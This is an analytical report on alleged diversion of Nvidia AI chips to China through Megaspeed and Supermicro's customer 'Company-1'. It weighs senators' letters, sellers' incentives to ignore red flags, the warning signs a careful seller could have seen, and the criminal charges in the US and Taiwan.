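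On 23 March 2026, days after prosecutors charged three men linked to Supermicro, Senators Jim Banks (Republican) and Elizabeth Warren (Democrat) wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. They argued that Nvidia's due diligence responsibilities "cannot be waived or outsourced" and that self-blinding would count against the company in an enforcement case (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

The senators' claim overstates current law, because sellers have no general duty to investigate their customers. But the senators are right that Nvidia can't pass whatever duty it does have to a distributor. If Nvidia's own staff learn that a buyer is probably a front, the company still has that knowledge, even if a distributor has promised to screen customers.

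The senators also argue that if Nvidia could not detect customers elsewhere diverting chips to China, it is "extremely implausible" that it can control how buyers in China use the chips it ships there under licence. This is only partly convincing, because in a licensed sale to a large Chinese company Nvidia at least knows who receives the chips, which smugglers hide. It would still struggle to find out who uses them remotely or for what.

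The critics' most serious charge is that Huang's public denials may have misled the officials who decided on Nvidia's licences. They say reporting available in May 2025 already contradicted his claim that there was no evidence of diversion. Singapore was investigating, and Malaysia's imports of GPUs had risen by more than 3,000% in a year. They also cite Chinese engineers who arrived in Malaysia carrying hard drives. The engineers are weak evidence of diversion, since they were presumably bringing data to use on chips that had stayed in Malaysia, and renting computing power was lawful at the time. The rise in imports is more suspicious, though Malaysia was also building many real data centres.

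Warren cites a later remark by Huang that is harder to defend. On 20 November 2025, Bloomberg published a video of him saying there was no diversion. The same day, the Justice Department announced the arrests of US and Chinese nationals for exporting AI technology to China. Huang may not have known of the arrests when he spoke, but the Financial Times had reported $1 billion of smuggled chips four months earlier.

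The senators quote remarks made to reporters, so to show that the denials misled regulators, an investigator would need to find not only that they were wrong but also that officials relied on them or that Nvidia told BIS the same thing. Warren was still cautious on this point at the December hearing. She accused Huang of lying to the public and to investors, but said only that he had "perhaps lied to government regulators" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

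Warren wrote to Nvidia's general counsel and the chair of its board's audit committee on 1 June. Her legal argument in this letter, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) also published, is more careful. She writes that Nvidia "may need to" investigate abnormal circumstances, and points out that a company can break the rules by "causing, aiding, or abetting" someone else's violation. That could apply to a chipmaker that does no exporting itself.

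She argues that Nvidia's board should have become involved after so many criminal cases over the company's products. She asked whether the audit committee regarded diversion as a material risk, whether it had reviewed customer checks and post-sale tracking since the Supermicro indictment, and whether it had used outside auditors. She also asked what evidence it had seen for the claims of "no evidence". The board could easily have answered these questions if it had done this work.

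Some of her evidence is weaker. She cites Culper Research's estimate that China still drove more than 20% of Nvidia's computing revenue in its 2026 fiscal year. Culper is a short seller that profits if Nvidia's shares fall, and its figure includes sales through South-East Asian intermediaries as well as illegal diversion.

The Reuters article on the March letter, in the version Banks posted, includes no response from Nvidia or the Commerce Department. The senators had asked Commerce to pause all licences for Nvidia's advanced chips bound for China and for intermediaries in South-East Asia. Nvidia was still making licensed sales to China that autumn, so any pause was partial or short. Commerce tightened the rules in November. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls this the first policy response to the scandal around Huang. The new licence requirement covers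 three of the four South-East Asian countries the senators named, but not Vietnam.

Nvidia also did some of what Warren wanted, though not necessarily because she had asked. News of its approved-buyer list came in July, and its board created an export control committee in November, five months after her deadline for a reply. At the December hearing, Senator Pete Ricketts still called for subpoenas of board members, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

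### Reported gaps in Nvidia's checks

*NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) reports that by October 2026 US officials had pointed to gaps in Nvidia's due diligence on smuggling. This second-hand account, in the technology magazine Engadget, carries less weight than a published finding by BIS would.

*Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose* (2026), a New York Times investigation republished in The Business Times, found that Nvidia had relatively few internal checks for vetting customers and tracking sales. It also reported that more than $800 million of equipment containing Nvidia chips went to Megaspeed in the eight months after Nvidia says it put the company on a block list.

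Other companies may have sold that equipment, since server makers also supplied Megaspeed. But if Nvidia blocked only its own sales, the block was of little use. In November 2026 Nvidia showed it could make server makers stop shipments to four countries, so it could probably have made them stop shipping to Megaspeed.

### When a suspicious sale pays

A calculation shows how strong the incentive not to look could be. Suppose a seller earns a gross margin of m on a sale worth V, for a gross profit of mV. The largest civil penalty for most AI server sales is twice the transaction value, or 2V. If the seller has a probability p of paying it, the expected penalty is 2pV. The sale is profitable on average when mV is greater than 2pV, so the penalty deters the seller only if p is above m/2.

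This calculation assumes gross margins of 75% for Nvidia and 10% for a server maker, close to what Nvidia and Supermicro reported for their 2025 fiscal years. The chance of a maximum penalty would have to exceed 37.5% to deter Nvidia, but only 5% to deter the server maker. Margins change from quarter to quarter, but each percentage point moves the threshold by only half a point.

On the $300 million order from the Malaysian company, the server maker would make a gross profit of $30 million and face a maximum penalty of $600 million. If the chips account for $200 million of the price, Nvidia would make $150 million on them and face a maximum penalty of $400 million. Nvidia has a much weaker reason to refuse the order under the same law, because its profit is larger relative to its sales.

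The chance of a penalty is also lower than the chance that someone discovers the diversion. Suppose investigators find half of all diverted shipments and prove in a fifth of those cases that the seller knew. The chance of a penalty is then 10%. The server maker's expected penalty is $60 million, twice its profit, so it should refuse the order. Nvidia's expected penalty is $40 million, well below its profit.

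Now suppose the server maker stops asking awkward questions, and the chance of proving knowledge falls from one in five to one in twenty. Its expected penalty drops to $15 million, half its profit. The order is now worth taking, although nothing about the customer has changed. BIS's rule against self-blinding is meant to prevent this, but it works only to the extent that BIS can show the seller was avoiding the answer. Where BIS can penalise an unlicensed export without proving knowledge, the server maker gains much less from ignorance.

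Settlements can also be far below the maximum. Seagate sold $1.1 billion of goods to Huawei and settled for $300 million, about 27% of the sales' value. The table shows how likely a penalty must be to make a sale unprofitable, for three sizes of penalty.

| Penalty as a share of the sale | Chipmaker with a 75% margin | Server maker with a 10% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 200%, the usual civil maximum | 37.5% | 5% |
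| 100% | 75% | 10% |
| 27%, as in the Seagate settlement | Profitable even if a penalty is certain | 37% |

A seller that knowingly supplied a smuggler would probably face a heavier penalty than Seagate did. Still, the maximum penalty is a poor guide to what companies pay.

The calculation also leaves out several reasons for sellers to be careful. Managers can go to prison, and a company can lose its export privileges. Nvidia needs the goodwill of the government that licenses its sales to China, and a scandal can cost it far more than one order was worth. If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, turning away a doubtful buyer only delays the sale until it finds another buyer. The incentive to overlook warning signs is therefore strongest when chips are plentiful or when a particular salesperson needs the order.

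A salesperson may earn a commission on a sale while the company pays the fine. Companies, though, may have had less to fear from prosecutors than their staff did. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating AI GPU smuggling scandal*, prosecutors had made clear by mid-2026 that they were investigating employees of Supermicro and Nvidia, not the companies. By November, scrutiny of Nvidia itself was growing, according to *Investigations of Nvidia mount amid growing questions of AI chip sales* (Appel, 2026).

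This means that a seller interested only in profit would often have had reason to ignore possible diversion, and Nvidia more than most. It doesn't prove that Nvidia or any server maker decided to do so.

### Why an honest seller may not be enough

The second group of critics would expect smuggling to continue even if every seller were honest. C4ADS (2026) attributes China's success in obtaining restricted chips partly to gaps in enforcement and in coordination between jurisdictions. A server maker cannot fix these gaps. For instance, it cannot compare Malaysian customs records with Chinese ones.

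A seller also can't decide which Chinese companies the United States should supply. In November 2026, Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his legal authority to publish data from Nvidia's and AMD's licence applications. From December 2025 to May 2026, BIS approved exports of 879,868 AI chips to Chinese companies, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that the two firms had requested, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026).

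Appel describes these as chips that Nvidia sold to companies linked to the Chinese military, but the figure counts approvals, not sales, and includes AMD's chips. It was not immediately clear how many reached China, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Only some were for companies that the Pentagon lists as linked to the Chinese military. The House committee identified four of these companies: Tencent (150,000 chips), Alibaba (75,000), Baidu (43,000) and BYD (4,000). They account for 272,000 chips, or 31% of the total, though other approved buyers may also be on the list. The Pentagon listed some buyers only after BIS had approved their licences.

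The US government authorised exports under these licences, so they are not diversion. Whether it should have authorised them is a question for the government, and better vetting by Nvidia would not have resolved it.

According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), some of Nvidia's license applications relied on possible fronts for chip smuggling to help make the sales. If the committee is right about these companies, Nvidia either missed the warning signs or did not think they were serious. But Nvidia had named the companies to BIS, so officials also had a chance to catch the problem.

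The government may not always enforce export controls. In CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*, a source claims that smuggling cases "died inside Commerce" and that the department's investigators turned to the FBI. If these insider allegations are true, even a very large maximum fine would have deterred few sellers, because they were unlikely to have to pay it.

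### Where the critics disagree on the remedy

Banks and Warren propose that future licences for Nvidia's sales to South-East Asian intermediaries include binding commitments by end users that independent auditors can check. A verified breach would automatically end the licence, even if Nvidia had not known about it. This would give Nvidia a reason to care about what its customers do with the chips after delivery, at least while it still had more to ship under the licence. But an honest seller could also lose business because a customer had lied to it.

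Critics who stress the limits of private vetting would rely more on government enforcement. An opinion article in CyberScoop calls for a mix of "policy, personnel, and policing" and controls that begin at the factory instead of the airport. Its author points out that export law does not stop Chinese companies from buying chips inside the United States, and that prosecutors often charge smugglers only with evading customs. The author also wants Congress to pass stronger due diligence laws, so the two camps overlap. The senators want BIS to verify end users in person before it renews any licences.

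The choice between larger penalties and more inspectors matters most when money or political attention is limited. If a seller weighs only the expected penalty, doubling the penalty deters it as much as doubling the chance of paying it. But a larger penalty for knowing violations also makes ignorance more valuable, so on its own it could lead sellers to ask even fewer questions. More inspectors would find more diverted servers whatever the seller had asked, but they would cost public money and need the cooperation of countries such as Malaysia.

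A legal duty to investigate every large buyer would address sellers' incentive not to look more directly, because BIS could penalise a seller for skipping the checks without proving what the seller knew. Enforcing the duty would still require officials willing to bring cases. The Senate Banking Committee has asked Lutnick to testify on 17 December and has authorised a subpoena in case he does not appear.

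## Could Nvidia have seen the risk? The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, is the best public case for judging what a careful seller could have known. The US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation into whether Megaspeed violated export controls, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). No court has found that it diverted any chips. Nvidia had to judge the company before each sale, and some of the most damaging information emerged only afterwards.

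### From 7Road to Nvidia's largest buyer in the region

Megaspeed started in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). It grew out of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company with ties to the state, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*. Its current owner is Swiftdata, a Singapore company founded only in October 2023.

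That was the month before the licence requirement for buyers with Chinese parents took effect on 17 November 2023. Swiftdata's director joined Megaspeed's board only a few days before the requirement took effect. The separation from 7Road may have had ordinary business reasons, but a seller had good reason to ask who was behind Swiftdata.

Nvidia made Megaspeed an official Cloud Partner four days after its ownership changed, according to an account of Bloomberg's reporting by the Thai news site Thairath Online. Megaspeed had no revenue in 2023 and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. In 2024 its assets rose from $33 million to $3 billion and its revenue reached $294 million, but it recorded spending less than $1 million in cash on investments. Suppliers, lenders or customers paying in advance probably financed most of the hardware. A seller that asked who was financing it might have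 learned who really wanted the chips.

The New York Times first reported on Megaspeed at length in October 2025, relying largely on anonymous sources discussing a confidential investigation. The newspaper put its spending on Nvidia processors at roughly $2 billion, according to APH Networks' *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Cotton (2025), which restates the newspaper's findings, the purchases equalled nearly 2% of Nvidia's worldwide data centre sales in 2024.

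Two months later Bloomberg reported a much larger total. Customs records from Malaysia and Indonesia showed that Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing 136,000 GPUs, between its 2023 launch and November 2025. More than half came from the Blackwell line, according to a summary by the crypto exchange MEXC. Another summary, by Crypto News Navigator, says Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when the AI Diffusion Rule's permits for South-East Asia were due to start.

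The two newspapers' figures are consistent if "most" refers to the Blackwell chips. Megaspeed would then have bought about $2 billion of hardware in 2024 and more than $2 billion in the spring of 2025. Another batch arrived in November 2025.

Some of this hardware came through Aivres, Inspur's Californian subsidiary. Nvidia could lawfully sell to Aivres, but the usual argument that Nvidia relies on its partners to check their customers was weaker here, because Inspur was on the Entity List and Megaspeed had recently separated from a Chinese company.

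### Which warning signs came before the sales

The table matches each of the main facts with the kind of warning sign it resembles. BIS published its red flags for AI chips on 13 May 2025, two days before the spring buying rush ended, so Nvidia could not have used that list for most of these sales. But BIS had already told sellers, in older guidance, to question orders that did not suit the buyer's business.

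| Fact | Warning sign | When a seller could have known |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed was new to AI hardware and had recently changed its name | No advanced AI chips before October 2022 | Before the sales, from company records and questions to the customer |
| Its owner dated from October 2023 | Unclear ultimate parent | Before most of the sales, from company records |
| It had $5.7 million in cash and no revenue in 2023 | Order far too large for the business | Before most of the sales, by asking for accounts |
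| Its offices were nearly empty and its executives mostly worked in China | Doubtful address, possible Chinese headquarters | Possibly before the sales, by visiting; public in October 2025 |
| Singapore was investigating servers sent to Malaysia | Diversion through the region | March 2025, before the spring rush, from the news |
| US investigators asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed | Official concern about this customer | May 2025, during or after the spring rush |
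| Megaspeed seemed unwilling to show inspectors some boxes | Resistance to inspection | By June 2025, after most of the sales |
| Customs data showed 136,000 imported GPUs | More chips than the known sites could run | December 2025, from records that sellers do not normally hold |
| Some of its ultimate owners may have ties to China | Possible Chinese parent | September 2026, from specialist research into its owners |

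Megaspeed's finances look like the strongest early warning. Its purchases of $2 billion were about 350 times its cash at the end of 2023. A new cloud company can borrow against its customer contracts, so this did not prove anything improper, but a careful seller would have wanted to see the loans and contracts.

The news from Singapore was weaker evidence, because the case concerned other people and the warning applied to every large buyer in the region. In March 2025 the home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said the government did not know whether Malaysia was the servers' final destination, according to Fortune. This still gave Nvidia a reason to examine Megaspeed more closely before the spring rush.

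Nvidia could also have checked the electricity supply. At eight GPUs and roughly 10 kilowatts per server, 136,000 GPUs need 17,000 servers and 170 megawatts, or about 220 megawatts with cooling. That is 22 times the threshold at which BIS later asked for extra scrutiny of a data centre. A server maker that supplied a tenth of the order might have found nothing wrong, because Megaspeed could have shown it a site large enough for that tenth. Nvidia was better placed to add up the orders, because it knew its own sales and could ask its partners for theirs. The US request for records covered both its direct and indirect sales.

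The evidence about the company's offices is harder to date. According to Cotton's letter, the few employees in Malaysia and Singapore rarely saw Megaspeed's executives, and the chief executive lived in Shanghai. An inspector who visited in early 2025 might have found the same thing or a busier office. C4ADS researched the owners much later, and even then concluded only that they "may have ties" to China.

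Nvidia could therefore have seen before the spring of 2025 that Megaspeed was a risky customer. The public evidence doesn't establish that Nvidia knew the chips were probably going to China. Under BIS's guidance, though, a seller that hasn't resolved red flags about a customer should not ship just because it has no proof of diversion. The public evidence doesn't show whether Nvidia resolved them, because what it asked Megaspeed before the spring rush, and what Megaspeed answered, isn't public.

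### Missing chips and Chinese tenants

Megaspeed had lawful reasons to buy many more chips than a small Singapore company could use itself. It rented computing power to Chinese companies, including Alibaba. Non-Chinese companies could generally do this lawfully until November 2026. Rental income may also explain how Megaspeed attracted financing.

But rented chips still have to be in a data centre. Bloomberg reported that Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand Blackwell GPUs when they visited Megaspeed's sites. If more than half of the 136,000 GPUs were Blackwells, Megaspeed had imported at least 68,000 of them. The number would be lower if "more than half" referred to value, since Blackwells cost more than older chips, but the gap between what Megaspeed imported and what Nvidia saw would probably still be tens of thousands. Epoch AI, a research group, writes more cautiously that Bloomberg's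 reporting "insinuates" a shortfall of this size.

Some of the missing chips could have been in storage. The buying rush came just before the planned permit system, and a company that expected to need permits would have reason to buy early and install the machines later. US officials found Nvidia chips still in boxes at a Malaysian data centre, according to Cotton's letter. An Nvidia official told Bloomberg that the company had inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China.

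Storage explains the gap better in June 2025 than in December, because AI chips lose value as newer ones appear and a company with billions of dollars of hardware normally wants to rent it out as soon as possible. But a shortage of power or finished buildings can delay an honest cloud company for months. Without the date of each visit and a count of the chips at every site and warehouse, the gap is a good reason to investigate but not proof of smuggling.

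US investigators are also examining whether Megaspeed is really a Chinese company. If it is, exporters would have needed licences to send it advanced chips, even if every chip is still in Malaysia. Aivres could be liable for its own exports without having known that Megaspeed was Chinese, while Nvidia's liability for those exports would depend much more on what Nvidia knew.

### Nvidia's account

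Nvidia says it checked Megaspeed and found no diversion. Nvidia treated Megaspeed as a non-Chinese company. In October 2025 a spokesperson said Nvidia had contacted the US government and carried out its own inquiry, according to a CNBC report republished by Newsio. In December 2026 Huang told the Senate that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. He added that recent media reports had raised further questions and that Nvidia was still investigating.

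His explanation for ending sales to Megaspeed in June 2025 makes Nvidia's assurances less convincing. According to Mollman, he told Senator Mike Rounds that inspectors had the impression that "they did not want us to look at some of the boxes". Failing to find diversion is weaker evidence if a customer won't let inspectors see part of its stock. Yet in November 2025, Huang was still saying publicly that there was no diversion.

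These positions could be consistent if Nvidia stopped selling as a precaution and then satisfied itself on later visits that the chips were present. Nvidia has not publicly explained how it resolved the doubt about the boxes, or why it did not mention a customer it thought too risky to supply.

Accounts also differ on whether Nvidia or Megaspeed ended the relationship. According to Cotton's letter, Megaspeed stopped ordering after Malaysia and Singapore began cracking down on smuggling in the summer of 2025. US authorities say Nvidia stopped selling in June. Both may be true, since Megaspeed was coming under official scrutiny at the same time.

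Nvidia would also find it hardest to claim ignorance of the risk after June 2025. It had identified a specific concern about Megaspeed before the company received the $800 million of equipment that The New York Times traced. Some of that equipment may already have been on order. But if Nvidia told its partners about the boxes, they had a red flag to resolve before shipping any of it.

### What the governments knew

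The US government began investigating Megaspeed earlier, in 2024, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Investigators requested Nvidia's sales records in May 2025. In June, US and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed Alice Huang. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) describes her as the company's chief executive at the time, but according to company filings and media reports, she stopped being managing director in November 2023. A seller trying to establish who controlled Megaspeed might have faced the same confusion.

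This timeline gives Nvidia a partial defence. Officials could have sent it a red flag letter about Megaspeed in 2024, or required a licence for sales to Megaspeed. If they gave no warning before May 2025, they let most of the purchases go ahead while investigating the buyer. They may have held back to avoid alerting Megaspeed, but Nvidia can fairly say that it did not have their information. The defence is much weaker for sales after the records request.

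BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies, including a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, on the Entity List in November 2026, about 17 months after the inspection. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not find that diversion had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026).

Singapore is investigating possible breaches of its own laws. It does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so a shipment that violated US rules would not necessarily be an offence there, though lying to a supplier about where servers were going might be. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that police had detained Alice Huang for questioning and restricted her travel, but that she was no longer in custody and was helping investigators.

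Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections. It has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs and check its compliance, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A full count could explain much of the gap in Bloomberg's figures. Because Megaspeed is paying for the count, it would be more persuasive if investigators could compare it with the suppliers' records.

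### Who was responsible for vetting

In December 2026, Congress heard conflicting accounts of who ran compliance at Nvidia. House members questioned Huang under oath on 1 December and the company's general counsel, Tim Teter, the next day. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Teter's testimony "absolutely" contradicted Huang's (Paoletto, 2026, *Nvidia lawyer 'absolutely' contradicted Jensen Huang*).

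Representative Gregory Meeks said Huang had named Teter as the person in charge of compliance, but Teter had replied that it "really wasn't him" and described a group of about 52 people. Meeks concluded that nobody was in charge. That goes further than the evidence he described, since a large team can have competent managers below the general counsel. But if the chief executive did not know who ran compliance, it is unclear who could have stopped sales to a multi-billion-dollar customer when the red flags appeared.

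Nvidia said Teter built on Huang's evidence and answered questions about its compliance programme. The committee released the transcript of Huang's interview on 4 December. Huang answered "I don't know" or "I don't recall" 260 times, according to ABC News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang 'certainly didn't tell us the whole truth'* (2026). Mast accused him of "willful blindness". Legally, willful blindness requires more than not knowing, and Huang's failure in 2026 to remember events does not show that he deliberately avoided the facts in 2025.

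Huang has admitted to an affair with Alice Huang, who is not related to him, which raises a separate doubt about the vetting. US intelligence officials reportedly suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence. This is unproven, and Singapore says it has not investigated her over such links. Huang says he did not believe she was a spy, never gave her confidential information and never received an official warning about her.

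The conflict of interest matters for export controls whether or not the suspicion is right. Staff deciding whether to block a customer might hesitate if they knew their chief executive was close to someone who had run it. If they didn't know, they could not ask him to stay out of the decision. Mast said he believed Teter, the company's top lawyer, had been unaware of the affair. If so, Teter could not have arranged for the chief executive to stay out either.

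Meeks also said that Alice Huang had asked Jensen Huang for a government relations job at Nvidia while he was in China with President Trump. Jensen Huang told Teter, his general counsel, about the request, and Meeks understood that Teter had advised against it. But Teter apparently did not know about the relationship that made the request most problematic.

None of this shows that Huang intervened on Megaspeed's behalf. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, which is some evidence that its staff could act against Megaspeed. Investigators would need internal records from before that decision to establish who approved Megaspeed as a partner, who reviewed its large orders, and whether Huang took part while he had a relationship with Alice Huang.

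## Do compliance departments hold when sales executives work against them? The Supermicro case

Supermicro's compliance team grew suspicious of a large customer, held up its shipments and sent auditors, but the customer kept buying. US prosecutors allege that Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder who sat on the company's board, was among those trying to get the shipments released. Some of Supermicro's own staff allegedly knew the truth and hid it from the colleagues whose job was to find out, whereas the main question in the Megaspeed case was how much Nvidia could have learned about an outsider.

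### The alleged sales to "Company-1"

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* summarises an indictment that prosecutors unsealed in Manhattan on 19 March 2026. The indictment charges Liaw, who was also senior vice president for business development; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the company's Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

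Liaw and Chang allegedly worked with brokers who had customers in China. They told executives of a South-East Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. Company-1 then sent them on to China. The servers contained Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 chips, and neither Supermicro nor the defendants had a licence to send them to China.

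BIS wrote its red flags mainly for cases where a dishonest customer approaches an honest seller. Here the seller's own executives allegedly directed the customer's orders, so they would have known which answers the company would accept.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors do not claim that all of them went to China. They say that at least $510 million of US-assembled servers were diverted between late April and mid-May 2025, and give no figure for the rest of the period. The AI Diffusion Rule's permit requirements were due to start in mid-May. *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Liaw had texted an executive at Company-1 in January, "We need to speed these up before May 13!"

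Company-1's growth was more suspicious than the rush, because honest buyers had the same reason to hurry. In the fiscal year to June 2024, it was Supermicro's 11th-largest customer, with purchases of $99.7 million. It must therefore have bought at least $2.4 billion in the following 18 months, averaging more per month than in that entire fiscal year. At $300,000 each, that would be 8,000 servers, which would need roughly 100 megawatts of power, including cooling.

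### What the compliance team asked for

Supermicro's compliance staff responded to this growth by holding shipments and auditing, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment. One audit started in late 2024 and a stricter one followed in August 2025. The staff wanted to know who would use the servers and whether Company-1 had enough data centre space for them. BIS recommended much the same questions to all sellers in May 2025.

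Prosecutors allege that the defendants and Company-1's executives responded with false records naming Company-1 as the end user and false leases for data centre space. Liaw and Chang also allegedly tried to get the holds lifted. Prosecutors accuse the defendants of deceiving Supermicro during its inspections and trying to deceive the US government during one of its own.

Liaw might have used his rank to overrule the compliance team's holds, or the team might have released the shipments itself because it believed the documents. An independent team would be harder to overrule but could still be deceived. The allegations point at least partly to deception, since there would have been little reason to forge leases for a team that Liaw could overrule.

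If the team did believe the leases, it relied too heavily on documents from the people it was checking. It could have asked the landlord to confirm a lease, or asked the power company whether the site had close to 100 megawatts. The August 2025 audit took place at warehouses, although Company-1 was supposed to be using the servers itself. Even a complete count of genuine machines would not have explained why so much expensive hardware was in storage.

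Liaw's messages may be the most important evidence at trial. In March 2025 the Company-1 executive sent him an article about people accused of smuggling Nvidia chips and wrote, "I'm very concerned Wally." Liaw allegedly tried to reassure him and kept asking about orders. In August a broker sent Liaw a Justice Department press release about more arrests, and Liaw replied with a row of sobbing emojis. If the messages are genuine and prosecutors have read them correctly, they are evidence that he knew where the servers were going. They are also evidence that he knew sending them there was illegal, which is usually the deciding issue in criminal export cases.

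### Who faces charges

Prosecutors charged each of the three men with conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States. The first charge carries up to 20 years in prison and the others up to five years each.

| Person or company | Role | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Liaw | Co-founder, director and senior vice president until March 2026 | Pleaded not guilty; trial due in March 2027 |
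| Chang | Manager in the Taiwan office until 2026 | Had not appeared in court by October 2026 |
| Sun | Outside broker and contractor | Pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026; sentencing due in September 2027 |
| Supermicro | Server maker | Not charged; received a grand jury subpoena and one from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) |
| Company-1 | Buyer | Not a defendant in the indictment, which does not name it |

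Of the three, only Sun has been convicted. The Justice Department's March announcement covers only the charges, so confirmation of his plea comes from court records. *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026) cites the docket, and MLex's *Supermicro consultant pleads guilty in US to role in AI server diversion* cites newly unsealed court documents. Sun admitted four counts, one more than he originally faced. The additional count concerns obstruction of justice. He pleaded guilty under a deal with prosecutors, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026).

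Freifeld dates the start of the scheme to around 2024, while China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) dates it to around October 2023. Sun's guilty plea does not establish Liaw's guilt, but prosecutors could call Sun as a witness.

### Two investigations that cleared management

On the day of the indictment, Supermicro said in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that the alleged conduct breached its policies and that it had a "robust compliance program". It put Liaw and Chang on leave and ended its contract with Sun. Liaw resigned from the board the next day. Charles Liang, the chief executive and another co-founder, later wrote to investors that the company was a victim.

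Two directors, Scott Angel and Tally Liu, led an investigation with an outside law firm and forensic accountants, and reported to the board's four other independent members. Angel had joined the board in March 2025 and Liu in 2019, according to Fortune (2026), so both had served alongside Liaw while the alleged scheme was running. This made their task awkward, because to investigate fully they would also have to examine what the board had missed, but it doesn't make their findings wrong.

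Supermicro (2026) published the results on 20 August in a one-page announcement. The investigators found no evidence that "any current member of senior management" had known of the scheme or of any actual diversion. The word "current" excludes Liaw, who had left. The investigators also did not find that the company had "directly" sold controlled products to "known" restricted parties or locations. In the alleged scheme, the sales went through Company-1 and the real destination was hidden from the compliance team, so this finding could be accurate even if prosecutors prove all their allegations.

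The announcement also shows that the problem went beyond the three men charged. Supermicro disciplined several employees in sales, technical support and business development, and dismissed some of them, for breaking company policies or its code of conduct. It did not say what they had done. The board accepted all the investigators' recommendations for the compliance programme, but the company did not publish them.

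This was the second time in two years that an internal review had cleared Supermicro's management (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*). The first review came after the company's auditor, EY, resigned in October 2024. A special committee of the board examined 11 export transactions and found no sign of attempts to evade export controls. Sales to Company-1 were already under way at the time of that review.

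The committee's export work concerned shipments that might have gone to Russia, according to the National Law Review, and it found weaknesses in record-keeping, tracking and training. The committee recommended appointing a chief compliance officer and a general counsel, as Fortune (2024) reported. Supermicro named DeAnna Luna, its head of trade compliance, as acting chief compliance officer the day after the 2026 indictment.

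Outside investigators have not finished. In June 2026 a grand jury subpoenaed documents about Liaw and the other defendants. The SEC has also asked about customers, including Company-1. Liaw's lawyer argued that the grand jury material could help his defence, and the court moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027.

### The Iran case of 2006

Supermicro had been convicted of an export crime before. Between September 2001 and March 2003 it shipped servers, motherboards and computer cases six times to a distributor in Dubai, and the goods went on to Iran without the required licences. BIS said the company's senior director of strategic sales knew, or had reason to know, about the embargo. In 2006 Supermicro pleaded guilty in federal court. It paid a $150,000 fine, $125,400 to BIS and $179,327 to the Treasury Department, about $455,000 in total.

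The company had set up an in-house export control programme before charges were brought, and it cooperated with investigators. A sentencing memo described the fines as "sufficient to deter other companies from committing similar crimes".

Both cases involve a distributor in a permitted country, a forbidden final destination, and someone in sales who allegedly knew about it. But they are more than 20 years apart, and prosecutors did not charge Liaw or the other founders in 2006, so the earlier case is better evidence about the company than about Liaw. Supermicro knew from its own experience that a salesperson could be the source of the problem, so it had reason to prevent sales staff from influencing the checks on their own customers.

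### The charges in Taiwan

On 24 August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over the sale of 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips, in a case separate from the American one. ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that the nine include an Nvidia manager, whose family name is also Chang, and two former Supermicro employees. Prosecutors say 74 of the servers reached China: 50 through Indonesia, 16 directly and eight through Japan and Hong Kong. The other 56 are still in Taiwan, where customs officers had noticed irregularities.

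The defendants allegedly obtained approval to buy the hardware through Flying Tiger Technology and forged documents to show that the servers were in a Taiwanese data centre. The charges include forgery and breach of trust, according to *輝達高階經理與美超微員工涉走私AI伺服器至中國 台灣檢方起訴九人* (何, 2026). Earlier coverage linked the investigation to Albatron Technology, a Taiwanese hardware company.

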